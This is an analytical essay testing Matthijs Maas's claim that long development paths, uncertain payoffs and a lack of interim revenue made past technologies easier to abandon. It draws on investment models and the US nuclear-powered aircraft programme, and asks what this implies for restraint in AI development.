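# When Technologies Get Abandoned: Long Development Paths, Uncertain Payoffs, No Interim Revenue, and the Case of AI

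## What is unilateral restraint, and which features are said to favour it?

Technological restraint is a decision not to develop a technology, or at least not to use it, when someone could have tried to do so. Historians of technology mostly study what people built, so cases of restraint get less attention. Some researchers worried about the dangers of AI have looked for such cases to learn whether anyone could hold AI back if that proved necessary.

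One of them is the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, who was then working on AI governance at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. In *Paths Untaken*, an essay for the academic forum Verfassungsblog, Maas (2022) argues that people are too pessimistic about restraint, because states and firms have delayed, dropped or never built many promising technologies. But he adds that certain features of a technology seem to have helped past actors hold back on their own. Development took a long time, the payoff was uncertain, and there was nothing profitable to sell before the work was finished. He also lists public aversion and having a single institution that "owned" the stream of technology. He judges that all five features "appear absent or less strong for AI", and that restraint is therefore less likely.

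The caveat matters to Maas's whole case because the record's relevance to AI depends on how far those characteristics explain why past weapons and machines were abandoned. If they explain much of it, even a long record of abandonment is little reason to expect restraint with AI; otherwise, the record may be more relevant than Maas supposes.

### Bill Joy and relinquishment

Maas starts from Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, published in *Wired* in 2000. Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, was writing about genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (manipulating matter at the atomic scale), and he most feared things that could copy themselves. He argued that defensive shields against them would come too late or be about as dangerous as the threat. The only realistic course he saw was what he called relinquishment, which meant "to limit development of the technologies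 that are too dangerous" by giving up the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. According to a press report archived by the US-based Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy (IATP), Joy cited as a precedent the US government's decision to stop developing biological weapons.

Joy also gave a good reason to doubt that the precedent would hold. Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons came largely from government laboratories and served military purposes. The technologies that worried him in 2000 had clear commercial uses, and companies were doing almost all of the development. He expected molecular electronics, which uses single molecules as circuit elements, to become enormously profitable within the decade and draw investment into all of nanotechnology, in which he included the self-copying "assemblers" he feared most. His argument, which Maas also made twenty-two years later, was that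 interim revenue from a fairly harmless product helps pay for the dangerous one.

Joy's account of the atomic bomb points to a different obstacle. The wartime project continued after Germany's defeat had removed its original purpose, and he thought the most likely explanation was momentum, since the first test was close. If he was right, a project can become hard to stop simply because it is nearly finished, even when, like this one, it has earned no revenue.

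The inventor Ray Kurzweil replied within months in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000). He argued that the developments Joy feared were inevitable, and proposed ethical guidelines and responsible oversight instead of relinquishment. Maas thinks Joy's picture of the risks is outdated in places but that his question still stands. Maas also explains why so many people agree with Kurzweil about inevitability. An actor that holds back alone gives up a large advantage and may leave the field to less scrupulous developers, while an agreement among all developers would be hard to negotiate, monitor and enforce.

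### Who holds back, and at what stage

Restraint is unilateral when one state, firm or research community holds back from a technology without an agreement that binds its rivals. For example, the United States decided to stop developing biological weapons before any treaty required it to. Restraint is coordinated when several actors hold back together under a treaty, a law or a shared commitment. According to Maas, treaties ended the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam era in this way. In comments about his research, Maas adds a category for restraint that outsiders impose.

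These features concern unilateral restraint. Maas addresses coordinated bans in a separate sentence, saying that AI also lacks many of the features that made weapons bans possible, but he does not name those features.

A second set of terms describes how far a technology had got.

- Delay means that a technology arrives later than it could have. Weavers got the flying shuttle, a device that speeds the thread across the loom, in 1733, after some five thousand years of weaving.
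- Non-pursuit means that somebody envisages a technology and nobody sets out to build it. The physicist Edward Teller's plans for a bomb of 10 gigatons, about 670,000 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, stayed on the drawing board.
- Abandonment means ending a programme that had begun, for whatever reason. The United States gave up Project West Ford, which involved putting half a billion copper needles into orbit to secure its radio communications.

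Only some of these are restraint, which Maas defines as a decision to withhold a technology indefinitely from development, or at least from deployment. The flying shuttle doesn't qualify, because nobody had thought of it yet. Abandonment is harder to classify, because a sponsor can drop a programme out of caution or just because it looks like a bad investment.

The historical tally can change considerably depending on whether "abandonment" includes decisions never to start a programme. In 2022 Maas wrote that states abandoned most of the 31 to 38 or so nuclear weapons programmes they had "undertaken or considered". His November 2023 literature review, *Advanced AI Governance*, gives a finer breakdown. Ten states acquired nuclear weapons, seven ran a weapons programme and abandoned it, and there is evidence that another 14 to 23 considered using their nuclear infrastructure for weapons and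 decided against it. On those figures, non-pursuit is at least twice as common as abandonment. Most of the states that held back therefore never started a programme. The prospect of a long, unprofitable development path may have deterred them, but the experience of funding one cannot explain their decision.

### What Maas's sentence means

Maas lists the three features in one phrase, "long assembly roadmaps with uncertain payoff and no intermediate profitable use cases", but does not define its terms. The least clear is "assembly roadmap". In engineering, a roadmap is a planning tool, which Muller (2010) describes as a way of relating markets, products, technology, skills and supply chains to one another over many years. "Assembly" suggests separate parts that must be combined, so the term most plausibly means the sequence of parts and steps that developers must complete before the technology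 works. A plainer term is "development path".

The broad reading of the phrase fits the rest of the sentence better than a narrower one, on which it refers to the time it takes to assemble a finished design in a factory. By that stage, much of the doubt about whether the design will work has gone. Maas's later vocabulary also favours the broad reading. *Advanced AI Governance* lists work on "engineering roadmaps" for systems resembling artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks) under the routes by which developers might reach advanced AI.

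A technology's payoff is uncertain when it is unclear whether the finished technology will work, what it will cost or what it will be worth. "Intermediate profitable use cases" are products that bring in money on the way to the final goal, and that income is interim revenue.

The sentence could describe a single condition, in which the roadmap is long, has an uncertain payoff and lacks profitable uses, or three features that each favour restraint. If it is a single condition, a technology that earns good money during development falls outside the pattern, however long and uncertain the rest of its path. If each feature contributes separately, a long and uncertain path still makes stopping somewhat easier, even when there is revenue. The two readings could lead to different conclusions about AI.

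The phrase "absent or less strong" is similarly loose. A feature that AI lacks would have a different effect from one that AI has in a milder form, and Maas does not say which features are which. He also introduces them with "including", so he does not claim that his list is complete.

Single ownership and public aversion work differently from the features of the development path. If one institution owns a technology, it can end the work with one decision, and nobody else may be able to continue it. Public aversion puts outside pressure on a programme, whatever the state of its engineering. But these characteristics can easily occur together. A secret military project, for example, may have one owner, a long development path, an uncertain payoff and no interim revenue. If the government cancels it, the cancellation alone does not show which characteristic mattered, or whether any of them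 did.

### The research behind the claim

In undated comments on an online forum, Maas described his survey of technological delay, restraint and abandonment, which had reached about 160 candidate cases. He offered it as a preliminary longlist and said that many entries needed much more analysis. The list includes his ratings, which he calls subjective, of how strong the restraint was in each case and how well the case transfers to AGI.

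Neither rating measures how long a development path is, how uncertain its payoff is or how much revenue it brings in along the way. The essay also does not match these features to cases. When Maas explains a particular decision, he usually cites other reasons: concern about risks, treaty commitments, bureaucratic infighting or, for the French hovertrain, conflicts of interest among state elites. He attributes the end of nuclear-powered aircraft to risk and cost. He comes nearest to the three features in a general remark that some actors stopped because they thought a technology unviable or too expensive, which is close to an uncertain payoff. He does not cite a long path or a lack of interim revenue to explain any single case.

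Some of the explanations he does give are open to challenge. He attributes the decline of the electric car in the United States after the 1900s to culture: buyers came to see petrol cars as more masculine, and they wanted to go touring. Touring takes range, though, and the limits of early batteries would account for much of the same decline without any appeal to taste. With 160 candidates, many of them still awaiting proper study, there are probably more like this. (Maas, for his part, thinks that the record under-counts restraint.)

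A collection of cases in which people held back cannot by itself show that some feature favours holding back. If most ambitious government technology projects take decades and sell nothing along the way, most of the abandoned ones will have these features too, even if neither influenced the decision to abandon them. A test needs to compare how often the features occur in abandoned projects and in those that carried on.

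Maas called the essay work in progress and said in a comment that he expected to develop the survey into a paper or post "within the next month or so". In June 2023 he discussed the research with the philosopher John Danaher on the podcast episode *Can we pause AI Development?* (2023). The episode notes refer listeners to the 2022 essay for the basics of the argument, link to his earlier talk on the subject at Chalmers, and still describe the list of cases as incomplete.

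His literature review that November, *Advanced AI Governance*, offers different explanations for this history. He attributes the slowing or abandonment of various technologies, including nuclear power and genetically modified crops, to indirect regulation, public opposition and historical contingency, and the cancellation of a group of weapon systems to treaty commitments, institutional infighting and bureaucratic politics. Of the five characteristics he named in 2022, only public aversion has a clear counterpart in those entries. The review adds no support for the three features, though this is not a retraction, since a literature review mainly sorts other people's work. His staff page, LawAI's *Dr Matthijs M. Maas*, lists selected publications up to May 2026, including a 2025 book on the global governance of AI, but none of the titles concerns technological restraint.

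So the claim is an untested hypothesis from someone who hedged it himself ("appear to have contributed"). He had surveyed far more cases than most people who write about AI, which is a reason to take it seriously.

### Three questions inside one claim

Testing the claim means separating the questions it combines. One is the causal question of whether a long path, an uncertain payoff and a lack of interim revenue make a sponsor more likely to stop. Answering it requires a plausible mechanism as well as a comparison between programmes that ended and programmes that survived.

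Another question is whether stopping for such reasons counts as restraint. A government that cancels an expensive machine because it will probably never fly has not given up anything it still wanted. If most of the cases are like that, the features may predict cancellation very well but still reveal very little about whether anyone can turn down a technology that works and is profitable.

Another question is whether AI lacks these features. The answer depends on present facts, so it can differ from one feature to another and change over time. Maas gave his answer in August 2022, nearly four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

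## Why would these features make a programme easier to stop?

In an invented example, a programme costs its sponsor 1 at the end of each year. At the end of the last year, the programme pays 40 if the technology works and nothing if it doesn't. The sponsor discounts future money at 10% a year, so it values 1.10 next year the same as 1 today.

The sponsor breaks even when the expected payoff equals everything it has paid in, with interest. The chance of success *p* at which this happens is

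*p* = *c* × [(1 + *r*)ⁿ − 1] ÷ (*r* × *V*)

where *c* is the yearly cost after any interim revenue, *r* is the discount rate, *n* is the number of years and *V* is the payoff. Over five years the payments add up to 6.1 with interest, which is 15% of 40. Over 15 years they add up to 31.8, or 79% of 40.

| Development path | Interim revenue | Chance of success needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | None | 15% |
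| 15 years | None | 79% |
| 15 years | Covers half the cost | 40% |
| 15 years | Covers the whole cost | 0% |

A sponsor who thinks the technology has an even chance of succeeding would fund the five-year programme but not the 15-year one. It would fund the 15-year one if customers covered half the cost along the way. If they covered all of it, the sponsor would have no financial reason to stop, however unlikely success was.

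Most of the rise from 15% to 79% comes from ten more years of spending, and the rest from the longer wait. If the sponsor spread the same total of 5 over 15 years, the required chance of success would rise only to 26%. So a long path raises the required chance sharply mainly when every extra year needs a full budget, as it does when the sponsor has to keep a team together.

The formula also helps clarify whether Maas means a single condition or three separate features, which his wording leaves open. When revenue covers half the cost, lengthening the path from five years to 15 still raises the necessary chance of success from 8% to 40%, so length matters separately. When interim revenue covers the full cost, neither the length of the path nor the chance of success affects the result.

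How easy it is to stop a programme depends on how much of the path is left. Ten years into the 15-year programme, the sponsor has spent 10 that it can't get back and has five years to go. The chance of success it needs to justify continuing has fallen to 15%, the same as at the start of the short programme. A long path therefore makes stopping easy near the beginning and harder later, even for a perfectly rational sponsor that has earned nothing. This fits Joy's account of the atomic bomb project's momentum.

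A long programme also has to get through more budget rounds, elections and changes of minister. If there is a 5% chance each year that somebody cancels it for reasons unrelated to its merits, 77% of five-year programmes will finish but only 46% of 15-year ones. A sponsor who expects this has less reason to begin. Suppose any cancellation comes before that year's payment is due. The five-year programme is then worth starting if the technology has at least a 17% chance of working, barely more than before, while the 15-year programme isn't worth starting even if the technology is certain to work.

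### Option value and the decision to start

The break-even formula applies to a sponsor who decides only once, at the start. In practice, a sponsor can often delay a programme or stop it partway. Economists call the value of keeping such a decision open its option value, after the stock option, which gives its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed price without requiring them to buy it.

*Time to Build, Option Value, and Investment Decisions* (Majd and Pindyck, working paper 1985, journal version 1987) models projects much like those Maas has in mind. The sponsor spends in stages, can't spend faster than a certain rate, can't recover the money, and receives nothing until the project is complete. One example is a new line of aircraft, where engineering, prototypes, testing and tooling can together take eight to ten years.

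In their model the sponsor knows the cost, and the uncertainty is about the payoff. If *V* is what the project would be worth today if it were complete, then *V* changes according to

d*V* = (μ − δ)*V* d*t* + σ*V* d*z*

The last term is a random shock, and σ, the volatility, sets its typical size. μ is the return investors require. δ is the income, as a share of *V*, that the sponsor goes without each year the project remains unfinished. Neither working on the project nor waiting reduces the uncertainty about *V*, because new shocks keep arriving.

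In the base case, the sponsor must spend 6 to finish the project, at up to 1 a year. The interest rate is 2%, the volatility is 20% a year and the cost of delay, δ, is 6%. At full speed, the spending has a present value of 5.65. Majd and Pindyck calculate that the sponsor should begin only if the finished project would be worth at least 11.02.

The required value of 11.02 is nearly double the cost, but the two numbers are not comparable, because 11.02 is what the project would be worth if it were already complete. Construction takes six years, and the sponsor loses the project's income in the meantime. Subtracting that income brings 11.02 down to 7.69, which is 36% more than the outlays. The remaining gap of about 2 is option value. By starting, the sponsor gives up the chance to wait and see what happens to *V*. Majd and Pindyck value that chance at 2.02, so the project must be worth at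 least that much more than the outlays to justify starting.

The threshold falls as the work proceeds, to 5.21 when the sponsor has 3 left to spend and 1.82 when it has 1 left. A project worth 6 on completion would not be worth starting, but a sponsor already halfway through should finish it. Doubling the volatility to 40% raises the threshold for starting to 24.53.

These figures are too high, though. Milne and Whalley (1996), in *New Analysis of a Model of Time to Build*, found that Majd and Pindyck had left out a condition that a solution to their model must meet, so their figures are close to the answer for a different problem, in which a sponsor can't suspend the work once it has started. Milne and Whalley give an exact formula for that problem and prove that its answer is an upper bound on the correct figures, since a sponsor who can suspend the work will start more readily. The lower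 bound, in all their calculations, is the plain net-present-value rule, under which a sponsor starts as soon as the expected benefits cover the costs. Applying their formulas to the base case gives the ranges below.

| Left to spend | Majd and Pindyck's threshold | Floor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 11.02 | 8.1 | 11.6 |
| 3 | 5.21 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 1.82 | 1.05 | 1.5 |
| 6, with doubled volatility | 24.53 | 8.1 | 20.5 |

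The correction changes Majd and Pindyck's conclusion that build time has its greatest effect when uncertainty is greatest. *'Time to build, option value and investment decisions'* (Milne and Whalley, 2000), a comment in the journal that had published the original paper, concludes that a long build weakens the effect of uncertainty. With a 12-year build and a 12% cost of delay, the correct threshold is less than 10% above the net-present-value rule, even at 50% volatility. With a three-year build, it is 60% above. A long build gives the sponsor many opportunities to suspend work, so the decision to start commits it to less. For the same reason, lengthening a very short build at first lowers the threshold relative to total spending, and only later raises it.

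In this model, a long path and an uncertain payoff can each deter a sponsor, but uncertainty adds less deterrence when the path is longer. This weakens one argument for Maas's list, which is that the two features reinforce each other.

The effect of build time also depends on δ, how much the sponsor loses by waiting. When Majd and Pindyck set δ at 3%, build speed made very little difference to the threshold, but at 12% it made a good deal. If δ were zero, the sponsor would never start, since it could put off the expense for ever and lose nothing. Urgency is not among Maas's features, but it may explain a lot. A government that needs a weapon within five years could make a different decision about the same engineering from one that would merely like to have it some day.

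Another limit of Majd and Pindyck's model is that stopping is only ever a pause. The sponsor halts when *V* falls below the threshold and resumes when it recovers, both at no cost. They acknowledge that a half-built factory needs upkeep and that someone has to retain the workers. For a research programme the loss could be much worse, because engineers who leave take their knowledge with them. A sponsor who expects to lose its team will tolerate more bad news before halting and will be less likely to resume afterwards. Real programmes should therefore stop less often than the model implies, but stay stopped for longer when they do.

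A more recent version of the model, Delaney's *A Model of Investment under Uncertainty with Time to Build* (2021), suggests that sponsors who dislike risk and can't insure against all of it would slow down rather than stop. They wait longer before starting, then adjust their spending as the expected remaining cost changes, whereas Majd and Pindyck's sponsor spends either at the maximum rate or not at all. Their programmes might then shrink for years, which would make it hard to say when they were abandoned.

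### Doubt that only the work can resolve

Uncertainty has the opposite effect when a sponsor can resolve it only by doing the work. *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects* (Roberts and Weitzman, 1981) models research that pays nothing until the end. The sponsor learns something at every stage and can drop the project at any time.

They assume that the final benefit follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*. They also assume that *s* shrinks in proportion to the expected remaining cost, *C*. The sponsor should then carry on as long as

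*C* ≤ E[*Y* | *Y* ≥ *m*]

where *Y* is a normal variable with mean zero and standard deviation *s*. In words, the remaining cost must be no more than the average of *Y* over the cases in which *Y* is at least *m*.

For example, if the remaining cost is 10 and the benefit is certain, the sponsor should continue only if the benefit is at least 10. If the benefit is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 5, an expected benefit of about 7.9 is enough. With a standard deviation of 10, about 3 is enough, and at 12.5 the sponsor should continue even if the expected benefit is zero. Greater uncertainty lowers the required benefit because it makes the best outcomes better, while the sponsor can avoid the worst ones by quitting. The sponsor should be even more willing to begin if cheap early work can resolve most of the uncertainty, as wind-tunnel tests on small models can for an aircraft.

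In *Sequential R&D strategy for synfuels*, Weitzman, Newey and Rabin applied the rule to the US government's decision, around 1980, about whether to subsidise the development of liquid fuel from coal. Estimates of the cost ran from $24 to $80 a barrel. Their base case is a $10 billion programme that would reduce the standard deviation of the cost estimate by $10 a barrel. They found the programme worth continuing as long as the expected cost was no more than $11 a barrel above the price of oil. So the government should have been willing to fund a technology that it expected to lose money, provided that it was willing to drop it. Weitzman and colleagues think that the money would not have been wasted if the government had stopped after the first stage, because the freedom to stop was what made that stage worth funding.

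*Investments of Uncertain Cost* (Pindyck, 1992) gives the simplest illustration. The first stage of a project costs 1. Half the time this completes the work, and half the time a second stage costing 4 is needed. The finished project is worth 2.8. The expected cost of finishing it is 3, so a sponsor that had to commit at the start would expect to lose 0.2 and would decline. A sponsor that can quit would do so if the second stage were needed, rather than pay 4 to get 2.8. It goes ahead, because paying 1 for an even chance of 2.8 gives an expected gain of 0.4.

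Half of such projects end after the first stage. Starting them and quitting them are both correct decisions, so none of the abandoned projects would be an example of restraint.

If a payoff is uncertain because the engineering may not be possible, the same reasoning implies that sponsors will start more projects and then drop many of them. The historical record can then show many cancellations even if no sponsor has become more cautious. A long development path adds to this effect if it has many stages, because each stage gives the sponsor new information and another chance to stop. These models leave out doubt about whether the technology would harm other people, so neither effect depends on it.

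### Cost shocks from outside

Pindyck separates this technical doubt from doubt about things that change whether or not the sponsor does any work, such as wages, the price of materials and regulation. This second kind of doubt can make waiting more profitable. Suppose a project costs 3 today and next year will cost either 2 or 4, with equal probability. It is worth 3.2 when finished, and the interest rate is zero. Starting now earns 0.2. A sponsor who waits will build only if the cost falls to 2, which gives an even chance of earning 1.2, or 0.6 on average. Postponing the project is therefore better, even though it would make money today.

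In Pindyck's calculations, outside shocks affect the decision to invest far more than technical doubt does. He takes a project worth 10 on completion, with spending of up to 2 a year and an interest rate of 5%. With no uncertainty, the sponsor should go ahead if the expected cost is below 8.9. If technical doubt is so great that the standard deviation of the cost equals the expected cost, this limit rises to 13.8. With no technical doubt, outside shocks of 20% a year cut it to 4.9, and shocks of 50% cut it to 2.3. He expects greater uncertainty to discourage most large industrial projects, except those like research and development, where technical doubt dominates.

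He then applied the method to American nuclear power stations at the end of 1982, more than three years after the reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. These stations were expected to take around ten years to build, and they earned nothing until they were running. A kilowatt of capacity was worth about $2,000 in 1985 dollars, and the average expected cost of building it was $1,435. The table gives the highest expected cost at which a utility following Pindyck's rule would have built.

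| Uncertainty about the cost | Highest acceptable expected cost per kilowatt |
|---|---|
| None | $1,550 |
| Technical only | $1,609 to $1,881 |
| Technical doubt from none to high, with outside shocks of 7% a year | $1,251 to $1,293 |
| Technical doubt from none to high, with outside shocks of 20% a year | $867 to $887 |

In Pindyck's model, the average station was worth building if there were no outside shocks, but even the smaller shocks made it better to wait. With the larger ones, he calculates that utilities would have done well to halt stations that were 40% complete. He attributes most of the outside uncertainty to continual and unpredictable changes in regulation. The expected cost is the same $1,435 in every case, so unpredictability alone was enough in the model to turn a sound investment into one to put off.

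Pindyck thinks the results seem to justify some of the cancellations of the time. Public Service of Indiana abandoned its Marble Hill station at 35% completion, and the public power system in Washington State cancelled four of its five stations, which were between 5% and 50% complete. The Zimmer station in Ohio fits the model poorly, because it was over 90% complete when its owner cancelled it, and the last tenth of an average station would have cost about $144 a kilowatt, far below any of the limits in the table. Either the remaining work at Zimmer would have cost much more than average, or the owner cancelled it for reasons outside the model. Pindyck gives a wide range for the estimates of outside shocks because they are based on only six annual averages, from 1977 to 1982.

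In the nuclear figures, raising the outside shocks from 7% to 20% lowers the acceptable cost more than tripling the construction time does. With moderate technical doubt and outside shocks of 7%, the acceptable cost is $1,397 if construction takes five years and $1,154 if it takes 15, a drop of 17%. With construction at ten years, the increase in outside shocks lowers it by 31%. Pindyck holds the total expected cost fixed when he varies the construction time, as in the version of the invented example where the sponsor spreads 5 over 15 years. In both, length alone has a fairly modest effect.

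### Rivals, contractors and money already spent

None of these models includes a rival who may finish first, a gap that Majd and Pindyck mention. If competitors might enter, the value of the finished project and the cost of delay would both depend on what the competitors did, and one would have to analyse the situation as a game.

A rival makes waiting less attractive because it might take the opportunity first. In Pindyck's example, waiting is worth 0.6 and starting at once is worth 0.2, so the sponsor should still wait unless the chance of losing the opportunity to a rival is more than two in three. Competition therefore justifies starting early only when that risk is large enough to outweigh what the sponsor would learn by waiting.

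Whether a rival makes a sponsor more or less likely to quit depends on how much the rival's success would harm the sponsor. Suppose that, in the invented 15-year programme with no revenue, the technology is certain to work but a rival has an even chance of finishing first and taking the entire payoff. The sponsor then has a 50% chance of getting the 40, well short of the 79% it needs, so it should give up. Now suppose that the rival's success would also do the sponsor damage worth 40, and that the rival will succeed unless the sponsor finishes first. Winning is then worth 80 more than losing. The chance the sponsor needs falls to 40%, the same as if customers were paying half its costs, so a 50% chance is enough to justify continuing.

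A company that fears losing a market is often in the first position, and a state that fears an enemy's weapon is in the second. The worry about leaving the field to rivals, which Maas reports in his Verfassungsblog essay, also belongs with the second. A long path, poor odds and a lack of revenue do not reduce that worry, except that a long path may put off rivals too.

The models also assume that whoever pays for the programme decides whether it continues and cares only about the return. Most large programmes involve contractors and agencies with different interests. Even when no customer is paying, the sponsor's 1 a year is income to the firms and laboratories that do the work. They receive it whether or not the technology ever works, and the longer the path, the more years of income they stand to lose if the programme is stopped. They also tend to know more than the sponsor about how the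 work is going. One would expect them to defend the programme and report optimistically, keeping the sponsor's estimate of success above the break-even point for longer than it should be.

The theory is mixed, however. Pindyck cites a model by the economist Jeffrey MacKie-Mason in which investors pay for a project and better-informed managers decide whether to continue it. In that model, the conflict of interest and unequal information lead to too many abandonments. Which tendency prevails in practice probably depends on who has the information and who can stop the project.

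Sponsors are also reluctant to write off money already spent. A rational sponsor ignores this sunk cost, except in so far as the spending has shortened the path ahead. That exception makes the reluctance hard to detect from outside. For example, a sponsor ten years into a 15-year programme needs only a 15% chance of success to justify continuing, so going on with a 20% chance is sensible, even though it can look like a refusal to accept a loss. The reluctance is easier to see when a programme slips. If the technology is still 15 years away after ten years of work, the sponsor again needs a 79% chance of success, and past spending is no reason to continue.

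People may continue anyway, and a small personal incentive can be enough. Suppose that ending the programme with nothing to show for it would embarrass the responsible minister as much as losing 10. At a discount rate of 10%, postponing that embarrassment for a year is worth 1, which is what another year of work costs. The minister would break even by continuing a programme that had no chance of success. Continuing looks better still if somebody else may be in office when the programme ends. This reluctance to stop grows with the sum to be written off, and a long path without revenue makes that sum large, so the features that make a programme easy to stop early on could make it harder to stop later.

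### Interim revenue and the people who depend on it

Interim revenue has the strongest effect in the break-even formula, and it also changes who has to act. Without it, a programme's managers must ask the sponsor for money every year, and the sponsor can end the work by not paying, but if customers cover the costs, the work continues unless somebody intervenes to stop it.

Stopping the programme also becomes expensive. If the invented programme brings in 1.5 a year and costs 1, stopping it at the outset forfeits 0.5 a year for 15 years, with a present value of 3.8, even if the final technology is impossible. Anyone who wants to stop it because the final technology is dangerous has to persuade the sponsor to give up that guaranteed income as well as whatever chance it has of the 40.

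Stopping a programme that already sells an interim product would hurt its customers, staff and investors as well as its sponsor. Customers rely on the product and may have built businesses around it. Staff have careers in a growing firm, and investors have bought shares at a price that assumes further growth. All of them have a reason to oppose a halt, and they are easier to organise than the people who might benefit from one, many of whom would never know they had benefited. A secret programme with no product still has contractors to defend it, but it has no customers to do so.

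Interim revenue could make a programme easier to stop in one respect, because the sponsor may be able to end development without writing off the whole investment. Roberts and Weitzman distinguish projects that yield benefits only when every stage is complete from those whose sponsor can stop at any stage and still collect the benefits. A firm testing a new product, for instance, can stop testing and put it on sale. A developer that sells one version while working on the next, as AI companies do, could in principle abandon the next version and keep selling the current one. How long it could do so depends on its rivals. If their newer products would soon take its customers, the developer has to keep developing just to keep its current income.

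## Why were nuclear aircraft, missiles and spaceships shelved?

Between 1946 and 1965 the United States tried to build a nuclear-powered aircraft, missile and spaceship, and abandoned all three. Each programme took years and produced no revenue in the meantime, and its sponsors could not tell what the finished machine would be worth. If Maas is right about these features, all three programmes should have been easy to stop.

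### Aircraft Nuclear Propulsion, 1946 to 1961

A bomber's fuel limits its range, and a reactor would remove that limit. Work on nuclear aircraft began in May 1946, when the Army Air Forces hired the Fairchild Engine and Airplane Corporation to study whether nuclear flight was feasible. In 1955 the US Air Force formally asked for a nuclear bomber that could take off deep inside the United States, reach any target in the world by a roundabout route and fly home. *Review of Manned Aircraft Nuclear Propulsion Program* (1963), an audit for Congress by the General Accounting Office (GAO), is the fullest record of the program's spending and decisions.

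The sponsors knew early on that the path would be long. In 1948 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency in charge of American reactors and bombs, had the Massachusetts Institute of Technology review the idea of nuclear-powered flight. The resulting Lexington Report found a strong probability that some version was possible, and recommended a full programme only if the government judged the cost justified. *Dreams of Nuclear Flight* (Stoffel, 2000), a University of Wisconsin student paper, quotes the report's forecast as about 15 years and well over $1 billion, while the undated *Chronological History of NEPA and GE-ANP* gives 15 to 20 years and $2 billion. The AEC then asked the Department of Defense what such an aircraft would be worth to the military, and waited more than two years for an answer.

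A nuclear aircraft needed a reactor light enough to fly and hot enough to drive a jet engine. Engineers had to develop fuel and materials that could stand the heat, test a reactor and engine together on the ground, shield the crew, build an airframe and find somewhere safe to fly it from. General Electric (GE) worked on a direct cycle, in which air passes through the reactor, picks up heat from the fuel and leaves through the jet nozzle. Pratt & Whitney worked on an indirect cycle, in which liquid metal carries heat from the reactor to the engine. The direct cycle was simpler, but it needed a larger reactor and a heavier shield.

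GE made substantial progress in ground tests. On 31 January 1956 it ran a modified turbojet on nuclear heat, a first according to the company's own summary, *Comprehensive Technical Report, General Electric Direct-Air-Cycle Aircraft Nuclear Propulsion Program* (Thornton and Rothstein, 1962). GE ran a second test reactor for well over 1,000 hours. A third, about the size an aircraft would need, overheated in November 1958 because of a false power reading, and some of its fuel melted. After repairs, Stoffel reports, it drove two turbojets at full power almost continuously for 126 hours. The contractor Convair also flew a B-36 bomber with a working three-megawatt reactor on board to study the radiation, but the bomber flew on its ordinary engines. No aircraft flew on nuclear power, and nobody built a prototype.

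GAO put the total cost of the nuclear aircraft programme at $1,040 million up to June 1961. The Air Force paid about $518 million, the AEC $508 million and the Navy $14 million. The programme earned no revenue. The AEC argued that the research on materials and shielding had been very valuable to the space programme, but it could not put a figure on the benefit. GAO also found about $17 million of facilities that had had little or no use, including an $8 million test building in Idaho used only for occasional storage.

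The sponsors also changed the programme's objective repeatedly, setting eight in succession between April 1952 and March 1961, by the dates in GAO's history. The first was a simple flight demonstration. Later ones included a bomber capable of short bursts at supersonic speed, then a slower aircraft for launching missiles, and finally research on better reactors. The planned date of the first flight changed each time.

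| Date of the plan | First flight expected | Time still to go |
|---|---|---|
| April 1952 | Late 1956 | About 4½ years |
| September 1955 | Second half of 1960 | About 5 years |
| Mid-1956 | About 1960 | About 4 years |
| 1958 | 1963 | About 5 years |
| July 1960 | Mid-1965 | About 5 years |

Eight years of work had brought the first nuclear flight no closer. Joy thought the atomic bomb project had kept going because it was nearly finished, but nuclear flight never reached that point.

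Officials disagreed about the reason. The chairman of the AEC blamed the changes of objective, and Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which strongly supported the programme, wanted firm target dates. Herbert York, the Pentagon's director of research and engineering, blamed haste. In July 1959 he wrote that most of the $900 million spent by then had gone on short cuts to an early flight and very little on a better reactor. The resulting engine was at least four years from flight and would then "just barely fly". Both explanations are plausible. The supersonic bomber, for example, had an ambitious deadline, and the Pentagon cancelled it in December 1956 after detailed design showed the aircraft would be too heavy and its supersonic range too short.

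The programme was hard to stop, even though it had no customers. In April 1953 the National Security Council decided to eliminate it as unnecessary for national security. The Joint Committee called in defence officials, and within weeks the cancellation was being treated as what the *Chronological History* calls a "misinterpretation". GE's staff on the project shrank to about 800 in 1954, then grew to 3,650 by late 1959. By the end, contractors had more than 7,000 people on it, and the Air Force was paying them fees at about twice the AEC's rate. This fits the suspicion that contractors will defend a programme whose only income comes from its sponsor. It took a change of president to overcome them, eight years after the Council's decision.

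President Eisenhower's last budget, in January 1961, halved funding for the nuclear aircraft and kept only one of the two engine designs, without saying which. On 28 March President Kennedy asked Congress to end the programme. He wrote that the chance of a militarily useful aircraft in the foreseeable future was "still very remote", and that a first experimental flight would cost at least another $1 billion. Idaho National Laboratory's *Proving the Principle* reports that supporters had promised a flight in 1963 for less than a fifth of that, though with a slow showpiece aircraft. Time's *Grounded by the Budget* reported "howls of consternation" from manufacturers.

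GE disputed Kennedy's explanation. In a post-mortem quoted by Stoffel, it attributed the cancellation mainly to the lack of a specific military requirement for the slow, long-endurance aircraft then under development. GE had an interest in denying that its engine had fallen short, but the record supports much of what it wrote. In June 1959 the Joint Chiefs of Staff could not state a definite requirement, though they still thought the work important. In November 1960 the Air Force replaced its requirements for a nuclear bomber with a plan for a test aircraft. The two explanations also overlap, since the military lacked a requirement partly because the aircraft on offer would not have been much use.

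The nuclear aircraft was also shelved because other weapons could now do its job. The Air Force had started its ballistic missile and nuclear aircraft programmes at about the same time, in 1946. According to the *Chronological History*, York concluded in November 1960 that long-range missiles, nuclear submarines, mid-air refuelling and American bases in Europe had made a nuclear aircraft unnecessary.

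Maas attributes the end of nuclear-powered aircraft to risk and cost. Kennedy's message fits the cost explanation well, but the passage in which he ended the programme does not mention danger. The risk was real. A 1957 review recommended flying only from a coast or an island, and the AEC later withdrew permission to use its Idaho site as a flight base. But risk probably made development longer and more expensive without being the reason Kennedy ended the programme.

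### How a rival technology ends a programme

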